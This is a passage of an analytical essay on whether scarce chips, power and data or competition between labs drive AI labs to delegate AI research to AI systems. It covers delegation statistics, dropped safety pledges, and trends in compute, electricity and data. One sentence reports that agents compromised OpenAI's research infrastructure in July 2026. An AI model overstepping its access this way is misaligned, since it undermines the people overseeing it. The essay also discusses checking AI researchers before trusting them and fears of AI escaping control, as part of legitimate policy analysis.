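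According to a comment on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause. That would require compute per dollar to quadruple every year. If prices fell by about 30 percent a year, the historical rate Todd gives, the same money would buy only about three times as much. In a chip shortage, prices would probably rise, so labs would have no surplus of cheap compute to return to. *Cruxes for overhang* accepts that a policy of making compute more expensive doesn't create an overhang.

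According to the essay, a limit can cause rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or labs get around it, and only if labs can catch up to where they would have been without it. Physical shortages rarely end suddenly, because power plants and chip factories take years to build and each one adds only part of the missing supply.

A lab whose effective compute grows sixfold a year for two years instead of twelvefold ends up with a quarter of what it would have had. If the missing compute arrived overnight, the lab would gain about seven months of normal progress. If it arrived over the next two years, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year, and the gap between model generations would shrink from 11 months to about nine. If growth only went back to twelvefold, the lab would stay about seven months behind its old path for good.

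So gradual supply makes a rebound much milder, though it doesn't always prevent one. Supply can also jump suddenly. If chip factories keep producing while data centres wait for electricity, labs could stockpile chips and switch many of them on when a single grid connection comes through. A legal cap on research compute could end in a day, and labs could then move installed chips from serving customers to research. And if a government lifted export controls, foreign labs could buy chips that already exist.

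Better methods can spread even faster, because a lab can use them on all its existing chips at once. One commenter on the essay argues that labs with plenty of compute neglect fundamentally more efficient methods, and that a limit would push labs to look for them. Some of these methods might also work at larger scale, so labs would get more out of new compute when it arrived. The essay's author doubts that labs are passing up such gains now. The sceptic's argument about experiments also supports the case for limits, because if ideas need large tests, labs can work through a backlog of them only as fast as new chips arrive. The backlog is more dangerous if small tests are enough.

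There is little historical support for the worry about overhang. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found no clear case, though the discussion under it mentions a partial rebound in land speed records that didn't last. But the lack of examples is weak evidence, because few technologies have an input like training compute, which can keep getting cheaper while its use is on hold.

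*Against “argument from overhang risk”* objects that the worry gives more weight to a side effect of delay than to the delay itself. An overhang would make a limit harmful only if progress rebounded so fast that people had done less alignment research by the time models reached a given level than they would have without the limit. In the two-year catch-up above, the lab reaches the same point after four years as it would have with no shortage. Alignment researchers have the same total time, but more of it comes while models are weaker.

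The overhang argument is therefore a better objection to stopping AI progress and restarting it than to slowing it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) similarly thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position, but is more sympathetic to "flattening the curve".

### When only some labs run short

A shortage gives the world more time only if it affects every lab near the frontier. Resistance to data centres in the United States comes close, since it affects many of the leading companies at once. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) welcome a slowdown, but they hope developers will use it to work on useful applications, not on alignment.

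If a single lab runs short of chips, power or data, its own models arrive later and its staff have longer to study them, but its rivals carry on. Carlsmith calculates how fast a rival could catch up with a leader that had paused completely, using an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, because labs would have less compute for experiments, but notes that AI systems doing research could speed up improvement.

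A shortage gives rivals less chance to catch up than a pause does, because the leader keeps improving its methods. Some rivals would also slow down because they rely on the leader's work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. A rival with its own chips and ideas would not be slowed in this way.

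## The case that competition, not scarcity, drives the handover

People who blame competition think labs would hand research to AI systems even if they could buy all the chips they wanted. AI agents already do many research tasks faster than people, and a lab that refused to use them would fall behind labs that used them.

This view rests on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that labs delegate research to AI because its help is useful. A company with no rivals would also want faster and cheaper researchers, but it could wait for good evidence that the AI was trustworthy. The second is that rivalry keeps labs from waiting, because competitors catch up or pull ahead during every month a lab spends on checks.

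### How much work labs have handed over

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic covered AI's share of its coding in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. In September it added a measure for research as a whole in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 summarised that report in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). OpenAI also published its figures in September.

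| Date | Lab | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that entered the company's codebase |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Led less than 1 percent of research and development work |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Wrote more than 80 percent of the code |
| April to June 2026 | Anthropic | Helped the typical engineer add eight times as much code a day as in 2024 |
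| Mid-August 2026 | OpenAI | Worked 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the research organisation |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Led about 26 percent of research and development work, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent |

Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures lines of code and not their quality. When the company polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

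Outsiders disagree about the size of the gain. According to a guess in an October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. But Kwa assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

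The 26 percent figure covers more than code, and Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. According to IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI had taken over. So Anthropic also delegated this measurement to Claude, and any bias the two models share would affect the result.

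OpenAI has gone further and set dates for handing over research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on track to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, as Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. OpenAI met the first target. It defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks that people assign to it, including ones that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company now aims to have the full AI researcher by March 2028.

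OpenAI's research agents still needed a person to step in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI's spending suggests that it finds the agents useful. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, roughly a software engineer's salary. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but if it were delegating mainly to save compute, it probably wouldn't use so much of it on agents.

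### The reasons labs give

Anthropic says it delegates because AI is "speeding up our work". OpenAI says automated research can make advanced AI cheaper, help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous systems.

Anthropic lists a lack of energy or chips among the ways progress could stall, and OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit on research as other bottlenecks disappear. Neither company names a shortage of chips, power or data as a reason to delegate research to models.

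The shortage Anthropic does describe is of human time. As agents produced more code, people could no longer review it fast enough, so an automated reviewer now reads each proposed change before it enters the codebase. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic has therefore handed part of the review to AI, and more chips would not have prevented this, because they would have let agents write even more code.

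Neither company says it delegates because its rivals do, either. Stated reasons are weak evidence, though, since few companies would tell customers and investors that a shortage or a competitor had forced them to delegate. Anthropic comes closest to citing competition in its September post, where it says it would expect its figures to shift if labs coordinated on pacing. If chip supply alone determined how much labs delegate, an agreement among rivals should make no difference. But such an agreement might restrict AI research directly, which would shift the figures whatever had caused the delegation.

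### A promise that depended on rivals

Anthropic talks much more openly about competition when it explains its safety commitments. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that promise in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026.

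Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism. Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone unless regulators get involved, according to Semafor.

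This is the best evidence that rivalry makes a lab less willing to wait, and none of these explanations involves a shortage of chips. But it is only indirect evidence about handover, because the promise covered the development and release of models in general. Dropping it doesn't show that Anthropic lets unchecked models run its research. Anthropic may not be unusual, because Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a retreat across the industry.

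Labs have sometimes accepted delays despite competition. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training relied on. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November is another example.

Competition can even give a lab a reason to check more. If a faulty model corrupts two months of research, the lab loses more when a rival is right behind it. In the earlier inequality, close rivals raise both $h$, the lab's loss from relying on a bad model, and $v$, its loss from a month's delay. Which effect is larger probably depends on how likely the lab thinks a serious fault is. OpenAI paused after agents had already caused trouble, which would have made a serious fault seem more likely.

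Competition also makes outside checks harder. When METR prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

### Accusations of racing

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported Coxon as saying that both companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. According to another Fortune report, Coxon thinks people at Anthropic know how dangerous the work is but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. This is one person's account, but the belief it describes closely resembles Anthropic's own argument for dropping its promise to pause.

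Anthropic replied to Coxon that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

A larger group made a similar accusation on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories object that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include both AI safety researchers and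 people who want AI to be developed as fast as possible.

The Center also objects that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'*. If investors reward it, a lab that delegates more research to models can raise more money and buy more chips. That would give the lab a financial reason to delegate even before the models had proved useful as researchers.

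Anthropic's critics see its behaviour as a reckless bid for power, while Anthropic argues that the world would be less safe if it alone stopped. Both sides explain its behaviour by its position relative to other labs, not by its supply of chips. Neither account is new evidence about what goes on inside the company.

### Do labs with fewer chips delegate more?

If scarcity drove delegation, the labs with the tightest supply should delegate most, other things being equal, and a lab should delegate less when it gets more chips.

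OpenAI's record doesn't fit the second prediction. The company says its available compute has grown significantly since 2025. Yet its agents went from working fewer total hours than its research staff before June 2026 to working about three times as many by mid-August. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the agents also improved over that period, and a lab's demand for chips can grow faster than its supply.

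OpenAI seems to delegate whatever agents do well, whether or not it saves chips. A lab short of chips should gain most from AI that picks better experiments, so that it can run fewer. But in August 2026, OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents did much more coding, technical help and monitoring of runs than in January, while high-level planning remained a tiny share of their output.

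Someone who blames scarcity could answer that agents are not yet good enough at choosing experiments, and that labs will hand this over too once they are. Anthropic has some evidence on the first point. It took 129 moments in research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude for the next step without showing it what happened afterwards. A second Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. At that success rate, even a lab short of chips would have little reason to hand over such choices.

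Comparing labs is harder. Anthropic seems to have been short of chips in 2026, if Todd was right that there wasn't enough compute available to sustain its growth, while OpenAI reports a growing supply. Both handed over much more work during the year. OpenAI's agents account for 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or 76 percent, while AI leads 26 percent of the work at Anthropic. The first figure counts hours and the second rates tasks, so they can't show which company delegates more.

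China should be the clearest test of whether scarcity or competition is the main cause, because it has far less AI compute than the United States and its labs face American export controls on advanced chips. If scarcity is the main cause, Chinese labs should have handed over more of their research to models than American labs have. There is too little public evidence to tell whether they have. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes evidence on the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

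Better figures would still be hard to interpret. A Chinese lab might delegate little because it lacks the chips to run many agents, even if the shortage made it keen to use them. It might also delegate a lot because it wanted to catch up, which would be an effect of competition. A fairer test would follow a single lab through a sudden change in supply, such as new export controls or the opening of a large data centre. If the share of research led by AI rose when chips became scarce, before the lab had a better model, that would support the scarcity argument.

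### How rivalry and shortage could multiply

Someone who blames scarcity could accept much of this and reply that competition turns a shortage into pressure. A lab with no rivals can wait for more chips. A lab with rivals and plenty of chips can keep improving its models through larger training runs while it checks its AI researchers. A lab with close rivals and few chips has a harder choice, because AI researchers may be its best remaining way to keep up.

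A simple formula for the cost of delay shows how the two causes could combine:

$$v = r \times d$$

Here $r$ is what it costs a lab to fall one month behind its rivals, and $d$ is how many months it falls behind for each month it waits before using a new AI researcher. Suppose $d$ is 0.2 for a lab with plenty of chips and 0.6 for one that is short of them. If falling a month behind costs $1 billion, the shortage raises the cost of waiting from $200 million to $600 million a month. If it costs $100 million, the same shortage raises the cost of waiting from $20 million to $60 million a month. The shortage triples the cost of waiting in both cases, but it adds ten times as much pressure where rivalry is ten times as strong. These numbers are illustrative. If the causes multiply, neither accounts for a fixed share of the pressure.

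A shortage that hits every lab at once may not raise $d$ at all, because the rivals slow down too.

Competition can also create the shortage. The number of chips a lab wants depends partly on how many its rivals have, so a race could make labs short of chips and eager to delegate at the same time. Shortages and delegation would then appear together even if the shortage had no effect on delegation.

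If this is right, more chips would help less than an agreement between labs. Extra chips would not reduce $r$, and they would lower $d$ but not to zero, because AI researchers would still be useful. A reliable agreement to slow down together could bring $r$ close to zero, and a shortage would then give labs little reason to skip checks. In a statement that Clark reprints, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other labs have asked the US government to support an international effort to make such pacing possible. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That is easy to say before anyone can verify a slowdown, but Anthropic's condition concerns its rivals' behavior rather than its chip supply.

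## How close the limits on chips, power and data are

Limits on chips, power and data can push labs towards handing research to AI, or slow the labs down, only if they cause actual shortages. In 2026 some labs pay a premium for chips, and builders wait years for electrical equipment, yet models have kept improving quickly.

The limits that matter this decade come from how fast companies can build factories, power plants and grid connections. The physical limits are much further away. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. The energy available on Earth to run them could grow 300,000-fold if AI's share of the world's electricity rose a hundredfold and solar power raised the total 3,000-fold. The researchers call these estimates rough,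 but even if they were a thousand times too high, there would be a lot of room for growth.

### Chips

Different factories make the parts of an AI chip. Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, supplies them with data fast enough to keep them busy. Advanced packaging joins the two on one base. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory limited the production of AI chips in 2025, but logic dies did not. This is fairly good news for supply, because companies can usually add a packaging line faster than they can build a logic-die plant, which takes several years. If packaging and memory catch up, logic dies may become the next bottleneck, which would take longer to clear.

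Chip production is still growing fast. According to *Data Insights*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Supply can also jump. Broadcom, which makes TPU chips with Google, shipped computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter. It shipped about 65 percent more chips, and each one was more powerful.

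The labs' spending is growing even faster. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

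Labs can outgrow the market for a while by taking a larger share of it. Most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI, so there is some left to take. Suppose the leading labs' use of compute grows 3.5-fold a year and world supply grows 2.5-fold. Their share then rises by a factor of 1.4 each year. If they held half of all AI compute at the start of 2026, they would need all of it by early 2028. If they held a quarter, they would need all of it by early 2030. They would feel the squeeze sooner, because other buyers also want chips. (The calculation treats spending as a stand-in for compute. If compute gets cheaper, the labs' use grows faster than their spending and the dates move closer.)

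After that, the labs could keep up their pace only if chip production sped up. Epoch AI thinks this would take dramatic economic changes, since the world already invests nearly $1 trillion a year in AI infrastructure.

AI labs may run out of money before they run out of chips. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's compute spending alone from about $40 billion a year to more than $2.5 trillion. So far revenue has kept up. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year by August. But growth in compute spending almost has to slow before 2030, even if chip factories could meet any order.

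Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence on whether chips are short today. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit the quarter before. It mainly blames compute bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Those short-term commitments accounted for $5 billion of the quarter's $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure bill, according to *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, from the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure, partly to replace the expensive chips with cheaper ones as new data centres open.

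Anthropic got its chips, but at a high price. It apparently couldn't get enough of them at the long-term price because the data centres that would supply them are not yet finished. A high price alone is not a binding limit, but this shortage is close to one, and it should ease as the data centres open.

Other signs point to a tight market for compute. In April, record investment was still not buying enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In June, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. Neither source identifies a lab that had to cancel research for lack of chips.

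Chips for running agents may be getting less scarce than chips in general. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips are better suited to running agents. But demand inside the labs seems to be growing much faster. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, it grows 4.6-fold in a little over two months.

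Chip shortages probably limit Anthropic now, at least at the prices it would like to pay. By 2030 chip shortages could limit every leading lab, unless the labs' spending slows first.

### Electricity

*AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a projection by Epoch AI that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts (GW) in 2025 to 50 GW by 2030. Five gigawatts running all year would use a little less electricity than New York City. Another tenfold increase over the following five years would take the total to 500 GW, more than all American homes and businesses now buy.

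Growing tenfold in five years means growing about 58 percent a year. On a smooth path, most of the new capacity comes at the end:

| Year | Capacity at year's end (GW) | Added during the year (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.0 | – |
| 2026 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| 2027 | 12.6 | 4.6 |
| 2028 | 19.9 | 7.3 |
| 2029 | 31.5 | 11.6 |
| 2030 | 50.0 | 18.5 |

Developers had planned to open 12 GW of data-centre campuses in the United States in 2026, but Bloomberg reported in April that only a third of that was under construction. That third is 4 GW, which is still more than the 2.9 GW the projection requires for 2026. The comparison is loose, because the 12 GW may include sites that have little to do with AI. Developers promised too much, but their missed plans don't yet show that AI has fallen behind the projection.

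The later years look much harder. Horton, citing the trade publication Utility Dive, gives waits of more than five years for large gas turbines. High-voltage transformers, which convert electricity to the voltage a site needs, have recently taken five years or more to arrive. A developer who orders either one today will probably get it after 2030. The 18.5 GW that the path requires in 2030 alone would have to rely on equipment already ordered, or on sources that don't need such equipment.

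Some developers have found faster ways to get data centres running. SpaceXAI advertises that it built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, and it has run the site on dozens of portable gas turbines. But Horton notes that these workarounds take longer as more companies try them. The turbines are also noisy and pollute the air, which has helped turn some Americans against data centres. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on data centres larger than 20 megawatts, and in July New York State put a moratorium on new data centres. A state ban mostly moves construction to other states, which a federal ban would prevent.

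The *Offgrid AI* white paper argues that power need not be a serious limit, because developers can skip the grid and build private networks of solar panels and batteries, which factories make quickly. Horton accepts that this could work for a data centre of 100 megawatts. But a site of a gigawatt or more also needs large transformers and other made-to-order parts, even if it never connects to the grid, so its owner joins the same five-year queue.

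The white paper may still be right about much of what labs do. A very large training run works best with its chips close together, but serving customers, running agents and testing ideas on small models can all happen at separate sites, so small solar sites could take on such work. Supplying 50 GW would take 500 sites of 100 MW, though, and each needs land, permits and workers.

Some transformer makers are building more factories, but they remember the last boom. American utilities and power companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, and then demand collapsed. ABB, one of the largest makers, closed plants and laid off a tenth of its transformer staff. A manufacturer that expects AI spending to fall has good reason not to expand.

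Whether power or chips run out first depends on how quickly chips become more energy-efficient. Suppose that America keeps its share of the world's AI chips and their total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent sales. If efficiency doubles every year, as in Huxiu's scenario, American AI would need about 15 GW in 2030. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, it would need about 91 GW. The projected 50 GW would be just enough if efficiency improved by about 58 percent a year.

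A lack of power already delays some sites, and it could well limit the whole American AI industry towards 2030. Anthropic, which would suffer from such a limit, says in *When AI builds itself* that constraints on grid expansion and chip production could hold AI back, but that it doesn't think this is likely.

### Text and tasks to learn from

Worries about data are older. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues predicted that labs would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In a less pessimistic 2024 revision, they estimated that between 2026 and 2032, labs would be training models on about as much text as people had ever made public. Chan and colleagues' date of 2028 falls within this range.

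The first deadline has passed, and pretraining has not stalled. Labs found ways to do more with the text they had. Patel and Han measured the gain in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

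Most of the gain from data came from finding more text and choosing it better. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 collection, a trained classifier filtered scrapes of the whole web for text likely to improve a model.

These results may not carry over to frontier models. The largest experiments used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a ten-millionth of the 10<sup>26</sup> that a frontier run can take. Small models benefit most from careful filtering because they can learn only a limited amount. Large models may do better with a larger, less filtered dataset, since heavy filtering leaves so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times.

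If better data is the main source of progress in pretraining, a shortage of it would matter a lot. Patel and Han point out that nobody is producing another internet, and that filtering a fixed stock of text can achieve only so much. Further progress would then depend on synthetic data, which labs use widely. Patel and Han did not test how far synthetic data can extend a dataset without making models worse, but they have no particular reason to think it will fail.

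Reinforcement learning tasks are the other substitute for human text, and a shortage of them would be much quicker to fix than a shortage of power equipment. Building a new problem and a reliable way to score the answers takes days or months, while getting an electrical transformer takes years.

Automated researchers might also improve the training text itself. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are the kind automated researchers could find by training models on different data and seeing which does best. A shortage of good text might therefore lead labs to hand this work to AI early. This is among the easier kinds of research to check, although a benchmark score won't reveal every habit a model picks up from its data.

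Data doesn't seem to limit any leading lab at present. It may by 2030 if synthetic data falls short, and nobody outside the labs has good evidence on whether it will.

### Whether shortages have slowed the models

If shortages had already slowed AI, the effect should appear in pretraining, which uses a great deal of both compute and data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how researchers measure it. They show a model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it gave to the word that actually follows, such as "chocolate". They repeat this for every token in a text the model has never seen and compute

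$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token $i$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. Lower is better. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent (a geometric average), and a loss of 0.73 means about 48 percent.

OpenAI's results cover almost exactly this range. Pachocki published the losses of 13 models on code from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November 2026 reached 0.732, as 机器之心 reports.

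Cotra and colleagues found the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to these points. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The factor is uncertain because the second period has so few models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as four to ten. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, did not speed up as much.

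Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. If the loss kept falling at the 2026 rate, it would take about two and a half to four months to drop from the unreleased model's level to that range. Pachocki also thinks there could be many advances in pretraining in quick succession in 2027.

Before 2026, by contrast, pretraining changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later (thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. Someone who believed in shortages might have taken the lack of change in pretraining as evidence that data or compute had run out.

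gw (2026) offers another explanation in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary human research together and then trained larger models with compute it already had. If so, technical problems, rather than a shortage of chips, caused the flat stretch, and the jump is weak evidence that AI systems doing research are speeding up progress.

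The curve could also be partly an artefact, a possibility the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. OpenAI concedes that its test text is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which makes the early losses hard to compare with the later ones. But that change came well before 2026, so it can't explain the recent acceleration.

Anthropic's losses are a useful second case. They come from different text, so their levels are not comparable with OpenAI's, but the trend is informative. 机器之心 lists these among others:

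| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. This comparison overstates the speedup somewhat, because a lab finishes a model some time before releasing it. So Anthropic's pretraining has probably sped up too, though less than OpenAI's.

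This evidence counts against the claim that shortages of data or compute had halted pretraining by 2026, though the models might have improved even faster with more chips.

### Enough compute to train, too little for everything else

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, some of them far fewer. Several of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. The 10<sup>26</sup> figure attracted attention because laws in California and New York use it to define a frontier model. The count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that since Anthropic said only "most", the largest models, such as Mythos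 and Fable, could have used more.

By a rough calculation, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is small for a leading lab. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might get 40 percent of that in practice. The run would therefore take about 70 million chip-hours, or some 32,000 chips for three months. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, so the run would occupy about 2 percent of it. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost around $140 million, and Anthropic spends about 70 times that on compute every quarter.

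A lab can therefore have plenty of compute for its final training runs but be short overall, because customers, agents and the work before a final run use the rest. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one run.

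Outsiders also attribute most AI progress to better methods. *My picture of the present in AI* gives 60 to 80 percent as a guess at their share. But methods and compute are hard to separate. Patel and Han argue that improvements in model design mattered mostly because they let labs use more compute. Without those improvements, very large runs become unstable or run out of memory. A lab with the improvements but no additional chips would have gained much less.

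Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). If so, labs have a reason to hand research to AI even without a shortage of training compute.

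## Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce compute

A lab whose chip supply has stopped growing can keep up its pace only if extra research labour can replace the experiments it can no longer run. The argument that scarcity pushes labs towards AI researchers depends on this substitution working at least in part, while the argument that scarcity buys time depends on it failing. Economists have a formula for how well one input replaces another, and the evidence on how it applies to AI research comes mainly from a decade of spending by AI labs and from an outside evaluator's eleven weeks at Anthropic.

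### A formula with a possible ceiling

The usual formula is the *constant elasticity of substitution* function. Applied to AI research, it is

$$R = \left(a\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)\,E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $R$ is research output, roughly how fast a lab improves its methods. $L$ is research labour, human and AI together, $E$ is experiment compute, and $a$ is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. $R$, $L$ and $E$ all equal 1 today, so $L = 10$ means ten times today's labour. As before, σ measures how easily one input can replace the other.

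When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so with compute fixed, output can't rise above a ceiling however many researchers the lab adds. At σ = 0, every result takes a fixed number of chip-hours, and more researchers add nothing. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $L^a \times E^{1-a}$, which has no ceiling, and every doubling of labour raises output by the same percentage. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab could in principle make progress without running any experiments.

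The table shows what happens to output when labour grows and compute doesn't, with equal weights on the two:

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour | Labour needed to quadruple output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | Impossible |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 | 27 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit | 16 times |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit | 9 times |

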